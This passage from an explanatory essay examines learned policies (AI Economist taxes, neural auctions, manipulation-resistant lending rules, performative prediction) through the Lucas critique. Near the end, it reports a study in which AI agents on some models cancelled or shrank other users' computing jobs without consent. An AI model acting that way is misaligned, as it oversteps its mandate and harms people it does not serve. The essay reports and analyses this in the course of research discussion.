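The formula's weakness there is an example of Lucas's problem. A standard regression on the simulated incomes and taxes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare when the researchers assumed a value of about 3. One reason is that the formula ignores the effects of trade between agents. When the tax rate on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest agents earn less, though none of them pays the higher rate. Zheng and colleagues used the best elasticity they could find in the formula, so a poor estimate doesn't explain why the learned taxes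 did better.

High earners in the simulation also learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years, which the researchers call tax gaming. Suppose a schedule takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% of anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. If it earns all 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 60. Tax gaming appeared when high incomes faced lower rates than middle ones, but not under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings therefore increase the total tax.

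As gaming increased, the learned taxes lost more revenue, but they still collected the most overall. The clearest advantage of two-level learning is that gaming occurred during training, so the planner could choose rates that worked well despite it. A planner trained on records from a country with rising tax rates would have had no basis for predicting it.

### Does the AI Economist escape the critique?

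Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt along with the policy. This is true within the simulation, because the agents' behavior isn't derived from records of an earlier tax.

The claim holds for a real population only if people learn as the simulated agents do, want what the utility formula assumes, and arrive at much the same responses. They would also need to have the same choices. A planner can prepare only for the forms of gaming that its simulation allows, and in this simulation agents can move income between years but can't evade taxes, emigrate or hire an accountant.

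Zheng and colleagues also relied on old records to set up their simulation. They chose skills and labor costs partly so that the trained agents' incomes would roughly match the distribution of US incomes in 2018. This match tests behavior under existing taxes. Two simulated economies could both pass the test and still respond very differently to a new tax, for example because extra work is more unpleasant in one of them.

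After Lucas, many economists tried to avoid this problem by building models from people's preferences and technology, which were supposed to stay the same when policy changed. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, examined such models and found that most of their parameters drifted over time. Deriving people's behavior from their preferences doesn't make a model's predictions reliable if the model gets those preferences wrong.

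Zheng and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They defend the assumption of rationality by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, but they also say that their simulation is not grounded in real data.

The runs with four and ten agents don't show that a learned tax still works when the population changes either, because the researchers trained a separate planner for each. Their comparison of the schedules suggests that moving a frozen one to another economy could be risky. The median distance between the tax rates from two training runs was 0.15 when both runs had the same setting and 0.57 when the settings differed. In a divided world with ten agents, even who lived in the half with more resources changed the schedule. When the two most skilled agents lived there, the planner set lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on low incomes, and when they didn't, it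 set higher ones. But different rates need not produce very different welfare, so these distances don't show how much welfare would be lost by keeping a frozen schedule.

### A test of the learned tax on people

In the 2020 version of the study, Zheng and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a simplified version of the game in groups of four. Each person played five-minute games under different taxes, in random order, and earned more money the higher their utility. The learned tax was a fixed schedule called "Camelback", with its highest rates on middle incomes. The researchers chose it from several learned policies that had done well in simulation, and did not retrain it.

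In the first batch of 51 usable games, Camelback did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity. It beat no taxes, but its lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant. In the second batch of 60 usable games, it produced significantly higher weighted welfare than all three alternatives. That is encouraging for a rule that had never been tried on people before these games, although each tax was used in only about 15 games in the second batch.

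The researchers had also made the experiment easier for the learned tax. They removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and trade was one of the main reasons for the learned taxes' advantage in simulation. The screen told players how many more houses they could profitably build that year, which made them more like the calculating agents in the training population. Because people earned much less than the agents had, the researchers also divided all the bracket limits by three. Without this change, the upper brackets would have been nearly empty.

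They also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins. Many of these games had connection problems or idle players. But a tax can also discourage work, so excluding low-output games could hide the kind of failure the experiment was meant to detect.

Some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The simulated agents had not learned to do this, perhaps because they could profit from trading with their neighbors. The Camelback tax schedule still did well, so the test supports the schedule more than it supports the simulation's model of how people behave.

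### The Good Shepherd

The AI Economist changes the rule while its agents are still learning. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, separated the two processes. In the inner loop, the rule stays fixed while simulated participants start with random behavior and improve it step by step:

$$\theta_p^{k+1} = \theta_p^{k} + \gamma_p \nabla R_p.$$

Here $\theta_p$ describes a participant's behavior, $R_p$ is what the participant earns and $\gamma_p$ is the size of each step. In the outer loop, the designer's algorithm adds up its own score over all the steps and adjusts the rule to raise that total. Then a new set of participants starts from scratch. The rule therefore has to work well both while participants are learning it and afterwards.

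One version of the algorithm calculates exactly how a small change in the rule would alter the participants' whole course of learning. This requires access to the participants' inner workings, which no designer has for real people. A second version uses only the results, trying many slightly different rules and moving toward those that scored well. In 12 simple two-player games, both versions matched the best standard strategy, and in the prisoner's dilemma they clearly beat it.

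Balaguer and colleagues used the first version to learn a rule that would maximize participants' total earnings in the investment game used in Democratic AI. The simulated players took ten learning steps under each of 5,000 successive versions of the rule. The researchers then tested the final rule on 236 groups of four people, who played ten rounds under each rule they were given. One player in each group had 1 unit to invest per round, and the others had 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Average earnings were higher under the learned rule than under equal shares, random shares or either of two proportional rules. The simulation had produced similar results.

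Dropouts weaken this evidence. When a player left, the researchers replaced that player's choices with random ones and later excluded these from the analysis, which removed 39% of all responses. The players who stayed had still shared a fund with a random contributor, which may have affected their own choices and earnings. And if people were more likely to quit under a rule that served them badly, the remaining responses would make that rule look better than it was.

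The result also seems to conflict with Democratic AI, where a rule trained on self-interested learners did worse with people than one trained on imitated humans. The learners in the two studies improved their behavior in nearly the same way, so the likeliest explanation is that the planners had different goals. A planner trained to win votes can neglect the rich head player, who has one vote in four, but a planner trained to raise total earnings needs his contributions. How much an unrealistic training population matters may therefore depend on the goal the designer sets.

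### Language models as participants

Learning agents start with no knowledge of human life. The *LLM Economist* replaces them with up to 100 workers played by a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a skill level drawn from US census data and a written persona. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Workers choose their hours and receive written feedback on whether the last change helped them. In one version, the model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and dissatisfaction lowers the worker's utility. Another language model plays the planner and can move each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points a year.

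The study shows why a planner has to wait for people to adapt. When a tax year lasted only 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare. With 128 steps, it reached 90%, and longer years brought no further gain. After a tax change, the workers needed about 120 steps to settle into new hours. Real people may need years to change careers, so a planner that judged a tax sooner would be learning from incomplete responses.

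The abstract reports that the language-model planner achieved higher welfare than the Saez solution, but the detailed comparison shows the opposite. With seven tax brackets, the planner improved on the US schedule by 93%, while a Saez schedule that the researchers found by adjusting rates one step at a time improved on it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. In another version, the workers elect a new planner every year. The researchers say this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve with the economy, but it is closer to repeated retraining. Yearly elections can correct a bad tax after the fact, but they don't make the simulated workers respond more like real taxpayers.

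There is still little evidence on how well such personas match people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared language models with the participants in published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The models reproduced the direction of the effects, but the models' numbers differed from people's and from one another's. On average, the models came closer than people to the optimal decision, so a rule trained on them might depend on better decisions than people actually make.

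Simulating people's average behavior accurately would not be enough either. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that an agent standing in for someone must reflect that person's own preferences, beliefs and ways of thinking. This matters for any rule whose success depends on a minority, as it does on one rich player in the investment game. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most work in this area has checked whether simulated behavior looks plausible or agrees with controlled experiments, but has not calibrated it against real-world behavior.

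Some researchers have begun to use real-world data. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) describes a 2025 simulation of 8.4 million residents of New York City. The simulation's developers checked the simulated residents' combined behavior against census and labor statistics. Placing such agents in futures for which no data exist is promising, according to the paper, but their behavior may reflect the quirks of the language model instead of the population.

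Lucas's argument also applies to simulations, because census figures describe people under existing rules. A simulation can match those figures and still predict the wrong response to a new rule. Language models also learn from text written by people who lived under past rules. A more convincing test would have a simulation predict the effects of a real policy change made after the model's training data ended.

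### When more than the participants adapt

All these simulations let the participants adapt but keep the rest of society fixed. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this leaves out much of what happens when people use an AI system. They discuss AI systems in general, and one of their examples is software that screens job applicants. Applicants may rewrite their résumés to suit the software, while recruiters change their criteria and personnel departments revise their procedures. Other AI systems also respond. Pricing algorithms, for example, retrain against one another and can end up with prices above the competitive level. In the AI Economist, only the taxpayers respond. It has no employers that restructure pay, no legislature that amends the tax and no software that finds loopholes.

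Trivedi and colleagues also claim that optimization undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behavior, the more reason others have to break it. This is plausible for a seller who profits from buyers' impatience, since the buyers gain by learning to wait. It is less plausible for rules that participants benefit from understanding. In the common-pool experiments, groups under the learned planner earned more as they gained experience. The claim is best read as a warning about rules that work only if participants act against their own interests.

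Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a designer could model all these responses, because there is no record of how people react to a system that has never existed, and because people who know that someone is predicting their behavior may change it as a result. They add that even a correct prediction would not be enough if people came to see the rule as illegitimate and resisted it.

Lucas also argued for openness, though for a practical reason. If policy makers want to predict how citizens will respond, he wrote, they "must take the latter into their confidence", because outsiders can predict people's responses only when both have the same understanding of the policy. Learned taxes make a shared understanding difficult. Zheng and colleagues write that their economies are too complex for them to intuitively explain the tax schedules their planner chose.

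## When participants become more or less strategic

Lucas wanted policy makers to explain their rules so that people's responses would be predictable. But people can also use an explanation to exploit a rule. Suppose a lender's software offers larger loans to people who make many phone calls, because people who do have usually repaid. To exploit this, an applicant has to know that calls count, work out how many extra calls are worth making, and have the money to make them. The applicant's strategic sophistication depends on all three, and each can change without the others. The lender might publish its formula, a programmer might release an app that calculates the best number of calls, or a phone company might cut its prices. These changes don't affect anyone's ability to repay, but each makes the number of calls a worse predictor of it.

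Greater strategic skill doesn't always make a rule work worse, as the three successive common-pool games showed. A rule can also fail because people are less calculating than the designer assumed. Skill does the most damage when participants can use it to gain at the expense of the designer or other participants.

### Why it helps if honesty is the best strategy

A strategyproof rule removes that opportunity. In the second-price auction for the bicycle, even a bidder with a team of analysts can't do better than bidding his true value. As long as everyone bids honestly, the seller's revenue doesn't depend on how skilled the bidders are.

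Bidders still have to know that bidding honestly is best, or trust someone who tells them so. If Ben, who values the bicycle at $200, misunderstands the auction and bids $230 against a rival's $220, he wins but pays $220, a loss of $20. The protection also applies only when a fixed rule is used once. A bidder whose bids will help set next month's reserve price may gain by bidding low today.

Boston's public schools show what can happen without this protection. Until 2005, parents ranked the schools they wanted, and each school first admitted children whose parents had ranked it first, in order of priority. Priority depended partly on where a family lived and whether the child had a sibling at the school. The school then considered children whose parents had ranked it second, and every admission was final.

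Suppose three schools have one seat each, and the families of Dana, Eli and Fay all like school A best, then B, then C. Dana has the highest priority at A, and Eli has priority over Fay at B. If all three families rank the schools honestly, Dana goes to A, Eli to B and Fay to C. But Fay's parents may realize that she has no chance at A and rank B first, which gets her the seat at B in the first round. B is then full when Eli's second choice is considered, so he goes to C despite his higher priority at B. He loses the seat only because his parents are less shrewd than Fay's. If they had also ranked B first, all three children would have ended up where honest rankings would have put them.

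Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied this rule with a mixture of honest and strategic families. They proved that honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at any school they don't rank first. Strategic families, in the equilibrium that is best for them, do at least as well as they would under the strategyproof rule that Boston later adopted. Admissions under that rule stay provisional until the end, so when A rejects Eli, he applies to B and displaces Fay. Her parents therefore gain nothing by hiding her first choice.

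People designed both rules, but a learned rule could easily have the same flaw, because an average hides it. In this example, one child gets her favorite school, one gets a second choice and one gets a third, no matter how the families behave. A designer who counted only how many children got each choice would see no difference. She would also miss the flaw if she tested the rule only on groups of families who were all honest or all strategic.

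### How training leaves some regret

Auctions in the style of RegretNet fall between these cases, because they are nearly but not exactly strategyproof. Dütting and colleagues don't rule out auctions that reward lying. Instead, they make regret costly in training, by adjusting the network to minimize

$$-\,\text{revenue} \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the estimated regret of bidder $i$. The number $\lambda_i$ works like a price on regret. If it is 5, a change that adds 0.001 to a bidder's regret is worthwhile only if it brings in more than about 0.005 of extra revenue. At regular intervals, the algorithm raises each $\lambda_i$ by $\rho$ times the regret that remains. Regret therefore becomes steadily more expensive, and training concentrates on revenue first and on honesty later.

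To estimate regret, the program starts from a false bid for each bidder and adjusts it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the bidder's gain. It saves the result as the starting point for the next pass through the data. After training, Dütting and colleagues search more thoroughly, with 1,000 random starting bids and 2,000 steps. Average regret in their tests was below 0.001, mostly in auctions where each item was worth at most 1 to a bidder.

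A little regret usually remains because allowing it raises revenue, and training stops before the penalty for regret is large enough to eliminate it. In one auction of two items to a single bidder, the network earned 0.554, while the best strategyproof auction earns 0.550. Training longer might not eliminate regret either, because the optimization problem has many local solutions.

Average regret can be low even when a few bidders could gain a lot by lying. If a lie gains 0.05 in one situation out of a hundred and nothing in the others, average regret is only 0.0005. A skilled bidder could lie only in that one situation. *Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) notes that RegretNet's training does not control the maximum regret. It proposes ConfRegretNet, which includes a model that predicts regret from the bids. ConfRegretNet keeps the maximum regret near a level the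 designer chooses while earning competitive revenue.

Regret is what a bidder could gain by lying if he knew exactly what the others had bid. A real bidder in a sealed auction doesn't know this, so he would usually gain less than these figures. But the average is calculated as if everyone else were honest. If many bidders start to lie, the network will receive combinations of bids that were rare in training, and regret may be higher for those.

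### Finding the best lie exactly

A search that improves a lie in small steps can stop at a good lie and miss a much better one. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) computed the best lie exactly to measure how much such a search misses.

Each unit in the network is either on, passing along a positive number, or off, outputting zero. Once the on units are known, the rest of the calculation is linear. Curry and colleagues therefore represented each unit's state as a variable that can be 0 or 1 and gave the problem to a standard optimization program, which finds the most profitable bid and proves that no better one exists. To make this possible, they replaced the parts of RegretNet that involve exponential functions with similar ones made of straight segments.

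The ordinary search, with 1,000 steps, found only 53% to 84% of the true maximum gain. In one auction with two bidders and two items, it estimated the first bidder's average regret at 0.006, but the true figure was 0.011. The second bidder could gain 0.017. Bidders paid about 0.44 each on average, so these gains were roughly 2.5% and 4% of the average payment. That is too small to matter to someone who bids once on a bicycle, but it would matter to a firm that bids millions of times a day.

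Curry and colleagues started their search from the bidder's true values, so the 1,000 random starts that Dütting and colleagues used would probably miss less. The exact method also has practical limits. In the main tests, average calculation times ranged from a few hundredths of a second to about 26 seconds, and the largest auctions had three bidders and three items. Each certificate covers only one set of values, not the whole auction.

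The size of this gap matters to designers who, like Zhang and colleagues, accept some regret because they expect few bidders to look for the most profitable lie. A designer whose own search finds only half of the possible gain from lying will underestimate how much bidders could profit by searching better.

### Paying people by how they use their phones

Bidders in an auction report how much they value an item, so the designer can at least try to make honest reporting their best strategy. Many learned rules are instead based on people's behavior, which people can change to get a better result. Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. The best evidence on how real people respond to such rules comes from a field experiment in Kenya.

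In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a smartphone app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. The app imitated the ones Kenyan lenders use to decide how much credit to offer. It recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent, and participants received weekly payments through mobile money.

The experiment began with weeks in which people earned the same amount however they used their phones. The researchers then rewarded single behaviors at random rates, for example by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This let them estimate how costly each behavior was to change. If a rule pays $\beta$ cents for each unit of a behavior, and moving from one's natural level $\underline{x}$ to $x$ costs $\frac{c}{2}(x-\underline{x})^2$, a person does best to choose

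$$x = \underline{x} + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

The estimate of $c$ was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of one cent per text or call should therefore produce about 29 more texts a week, but only two more calls. Complex features, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple totals.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average. Taking all differences into account, people at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

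Differences in how much people game a rule do more harm than the gaming itself. If everyone sends 29 extra texts, the designer can subtract the value of 29 texts from every payment. If one person sends 20 extra and another sends 40, she can't tell who naturally texts a lot and who is good at gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the study, points out that manipulation would not make predictions less accurate if everyone were equally able to manipulate. Manipulation can even make predictions more accurate if the people who find it easiest are those the designer wants to reward.

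In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings for using the phone like a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a standard method that predicts an outcome from a few features and assumes that behavior will stay the same. The manipulation-resistant rules used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond. With one feature, such a rule minimizes

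$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta\,(\underline{x} + \gamma\beta/c)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is what the designer would pay if she knew the person's true type, $\alpha$ is a fixed payment and $\gamma$ is the person's skill at gaming. The ordinary rule for income, for instance, deducted 0.40 cents for every text sent. The resistant rule deducted only 0.11 cents, plus 0.12 for every text sent or received in the evening, and kept most of the reward for making calls.

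Some participants learned only which type the app was looking for. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator with sliders to see how much different behavior would earn. The online appendix to the 2026 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* explains that people in focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app showed the formulas in whole shillings, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls. Disclosure therefore told people the rule and helped them work out a best response.

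The table shows the typical error in weekly payments, measured as the root mean squared difference between what a rule paid a person and what it should have paid, averaged over all types.

| Condition | Ordinary rules | Manipulation-resistant rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed (predicted) | $7.78 | $4.02 |
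| Reward, rule disclosed (observed) | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rules by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. If the designer also switched to resistant rules, the error would be only 9.3% higher than with hidden ordinary rules (standard error 4.2 points). Disclosure raised the resistant rules' own error by about 11%. Among disclosed rules, the resistant ones had an error 11% lower than the ordinary ones ($p = 0.021$). Among hidden rules, the difference was only 2% and could have been chance ($p = 0.089$).

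The experiment is good evidence that a designer can allow for manipulation in advance, but the benefit was much smaller than the researchers' model predicted. The model predicted that disclosed resistant rules would have an error $3.76 lower than ordinary ones, but the actual difference was $0.51. The resistant rules did about as well as predicted, while the ordinary rules did far better than predicted because people exploited them less.

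Each challenge lasted less than a week, and borrowers who depend on a lender for years would have more time to learn how to game its rules. The phone data also predicted income and intelligence only weakly, so lenders with better data could lose more accuracy.

### Responses in the wrong direction

When the rule was hidden, people often changed their behavior in ways that lowered their payment. Of the estimated effects on behavior across all the challenges, 61.4% went against the incentive and 38.5% went with it. When the rule was disclosed, 75.4% went with the incentive, although only 16.7% did so by a statistically significant amount. For example, the app rewarded would-be high earners for making more calls and sending fewer texts. People who didn't know this made about 5 fewer calls than usual and sent about 12 more texts. Those who knew made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts.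 These individual estimates are imprecise, but the pattern across challenges suggests that many people tried to game the hidden rule and guessed wrong about what it rewarded.

Hiding a rule can work for a while against ordinary participants, but it offers little protection against a determined expert. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in a day.

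Many models of strategic classification ignore such differences and assume that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption describes real populations poorly. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 620, and each applicant would pay to raise his score by up to 30 points to get a loan. In the standard model, everyone between 590 and 620 moves to exactly 620, and everyone else keeps the score they have. The lender should then see a spike at 620 and nobody just below it.

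Real scores don't show such a spike. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to US credit scores from 2003, which were distributed smoothly even though 620 was a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants can post fake reviews, but the ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. These examples are suggestive but not decisive. Lenders used different cutoffs and considered other information, which would blur a spike even if applicants were perfectly strategic.

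Scores on New York's high school exit exams did bunch just above the pass marks until a reform around 2012, because the teachers who graded the exams knew the cutoffs and could raise a student's score. The bunching disappeared after the reform took away most of that power. Students still wanted to pass and could find out the pass mark, but they couldn't control their scores precisely enough to land just above it.

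A designer who expects perfect gaming can also do harm. If every applicant can add 30 points, the lender can restore the old standard by raising the cutoff to 650. Applicants who start between 620 and 649 will pay to reach it, and those who start lower will find it too expensive. The lender then approves the right people, but many of them have to pay to raise scores that were already good enough, and an applicant with a score of 630 who doesn't do so is rejected. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the cost to qualified people of being accepted the *social burden*. They prove that the cutoff chosen under the standard model maximizes this burden within a broad class of models of behavior.

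Their alternative assumes that each person responds to a slightly mistaken version of the rule. Some applicants aim for 610, miss the cutoff and waste their effort, while others aim for 640 and do more than they need to. The population's overall response therefore changes smoothly as the cutoff moves, and the best cutoff is lower than the standard model recommends. The designer can estimate the size of people's mistakes from data about individuals, without first trying out a rule.

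### When some people can reach a cutoff more easily

*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) works out what a designer should do when groups differ in how easily they can meet the conditions for help. Its example is a program that subsidizes people who want to build a credit history. An applicant can improve his record by getting someone with an old credit card to add him to the account, which may not change his finances. He may then enter a program that does him no good.

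Let $\tau$ be the benefit a person would get from the program, as predicted from his original record. It can be negative. The agency wants to admit everyone with $\tau \ge 0$, but people can raise their apparent $\tau$ at a cost. In Bong's model, a person finds it worthwhile to raise it by at most

$$\rho = \frac{b\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how expensive it is to change the record and $b$ how strongly the score depends on it. If the agency announces a cutoff of $k$, everyone with $\tau \ge k - \rho$ gets in. When $\rho$ is the same for everybody, the agency can set $k = \rho$ and admit exactly the right people.

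That correction fails if participants become more or less strategic. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.70 and the agency announces a cutoff of 0.70. If new software halves the cost of changing a record, $\rho$ rises to 0.99, and the program admits people whom it harms by up to 0.29. If the cost instead doubles, $\rho$ falls to about 0.49, and people who would benefit by up to 0.21 can no longer get in.

No single cutoff is right for everyone when groups are unequal. Bong simulated three groups with $\rho$ equal to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The table shows the average loss compared with the ideal benefit of about 0.30 per person.

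| Announced cutoff | Total loss | Loss from admitting people it harms | Loss from missing people it would help | Loss in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| 0.77 (highest total benefit) | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| 0.90 (admits nobody it harms) | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| 0.63 (smallest loss for any group) | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
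| A separate cutoff for each group | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Ignoring manipulation loses almost half of the possible benefit, and any of the corrections recovers most of that loss. The corrections differ in who bears the rest. At a cutoff of 0.90, members of the group that finds manipulation hardest get in only if they would gain at least 0.55. By the same arithmetic, an applicant who doesn't manipulate at all would have to gain 0.90. As in Boston, the people who lose are those who are honest or find manipulation too hard. Separate cutoffs would fix most of this, but Bong notes that they may face legal or institutional obstacles.

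The model assumes that applicants respond perfectly, given their costs, so it is open to Jagadeesan and colleagues' criticism. When Bong added random errors to applicants' responses in a separate simulation, no single value of $\rho$ had to fit the data. The model's welfare calculation also omits the money people spend on manipulation, so a cutoff that admits exactly the right people can still impose a large social burden.

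### AI agents that act for people

The people in these examples differ in skill because they differ in knowledge, time and money. AI agents acting for them could reduce all three differences, because an agent can read a published rule, test many responses and carry out the best one at little cost. If most participants start using such agents within a year, the whole population's sophistication could rise faster than it would through experience.

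A strategyproof rule would stay safe as long as the agents knew what their users wanted. A nearly strategyproof auction would be more vulnerable, but an agent without access to the auction's network would have to learn from the results of its own bids, which would be slower than the searches designers run.

In Boston, if only Fay's family used an agent, Eli would lose his place, but if both families did, he would keep it. So if unequal access to good advice has made a rule unfair, giving everyone access can make it fair again. Similarly, the designer of the Kenyan payments could subtract a change in behavior that was the same for everyone.

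Current agents don't behave like a population of expert players. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 situations where several users' requests competed for something the users shared. It compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

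The separate agents did badly mainly because they failed to coordinate, not because they pursued their users' interests too cleverly. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent that does nothing is probably not playing a best response for its user. Some models were more aggressive. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial, while those running on Opus 5 never did.

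Small changes in instructions had large effects. In a simulated clinic, each agent tried to get an urgent appointment for its patient in a full calendar. Teams of Opus 5 agents booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient in 70.5% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day booking, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose to 95.3%. A single agent succeeded in 84.3% of cases without these instructions.

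These situations tested coordination, not whether agents can exploit a tax or an auction. But they suggest that agents' sophistication depends on which models people use and how companies instruct those models. A designer who tests a rule on this year's agents could face a different population after a software update, even with the same users.

Agents that run on the same model may also act alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents made choices based on the same record of past results, and some models chose the same option every time. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25 with the model Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12, so the improvement came from differences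 between the agents and not merely from having a number in the prompt. Another model, Haiku, chose the same option in every condition.

Such uniformity is dangerous for a rule that depends on some participants failing to respond, such as the online course's price drop from 10 to 4 in the second week. If human buyers learned one by one to wait, the seller's revenue would fall slowly, and she could go back to a fixed price before she lost much. If buyers all used the same shopping agent, a single update could make them all wait, and her revenue would drop from 7 to 4 per buyer within a week.

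## When a rule is relearned from the people it governs

A seller whose buyers have changed can optimize her price again on new data. This works well when she did not cause the change. For example, after the share of people who valued the online course at 10 dollars fell to 0.2, new price trials would lead her to lower the price from 10 dollars to 4, which would double her revenue.

Retraining works less well when the rule itself has shaped the data. If shopping agents make every high-value buyer wait for the price cut, the seller's records show everyone buying at 4 and nobody at 10. An algorithm that treated 4 as the most anyone would pay would charge 4 from the start. She would keep earning 4 per buyer, although half of the buyers still value the course at 10 and a fixed price of 10 would earn an average of 5 per buyer.

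These buyers respond to the prices they expect and aren't trying to mislead the algorithm. Retraining is even riskier when people realize that their current behavior will determine the next rule.

### When people only react

Suppose a delivery company gives its drivers a target of $\theta$ parcels an hour, and they respond by delivering $10 + b\theta$ on average. Each month, the company resets the target to the previous month's average:

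$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + b\,\theta_t.$$

If $b = 0.5$, a target of 10 becomes 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and approaches 20. In general, retraining leaves the target unchanged only at $10/(1-b)$. Each retraining multiplies the distance from this value by $b$, so the target settles there if $|b|$ is below 1 and doesn't settle otherwise. With $b = -1$, where high targets discourage the drivers, it alternates between 10 and 0. With $b = 1.2$, it goes from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keeps rising.

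*Performative Prediction*, by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general theory of this process. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ again be the population that results from using a rule $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the designer's loss, such as her prediction error. A stable rule $\theta_{PS}$ and an optimal rule $\theta_{PO}$ satisfy

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbf{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbf{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

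A rule is stable if it is the best one for the population it has produced. It is optimal if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the population it would produce. Retraining can find only stable rules, because it compares all candidates on the same data.

If the delivery company wants only an accurate target, a target of 20 is both stable and optimal. If it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, retraining still settles on 20, but a target of 30 would lead to 25 parcels an hour.

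The two can differ even when the designer cares only about accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a bank whose high interest rates push borrowers into default. Suppose half the applicants are risky and half are safe. The bank predicts that a share $0.5 + \theta$ of the risky ones and $0.5 - \theta$ of the safe ones will default, and it uses these predictions to set interest rates. The true shares are $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ for the risky applicants and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$ for the safe ones.

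At the stable value, $\theta = 0.25$, the bank predicts that 75% of risky borrowers will default, and 75% do. But its average squared error is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$, where it predicts 83% and 77% default. These predictions are too extreme, but they make the outcomes within each group more alike and so easier to predict, which lowers the error from 0.188 to 0.183. The bank becomes more accurate partly by pushing more risky borrowers into default, so a rule that is optimal for the designer may be bad for some of the people it governs.

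Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable rule if the population does not change too much when the rule changes, and if the loss is smooth and rises steeply enough away from its minimum. For the delivery target, with squared error as the loss, these conditions hold exactly when $|b|$ is below 1. Under similar conditions, every stable rule is close to every optimal one, and the maximum distance between them shrinks as people's responses weaken.

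If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the designer predicts less than one-half and 0 otherwise, so her retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0. Prices can easily violate the conditions, since a small increase can make a buyer stop buying.

The theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same population. The day-care parents did not behave this way, since they kept coming late after the fine ended. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) describes later work by Brown and others in which the population's response depends on its own past as well as on the current rule.

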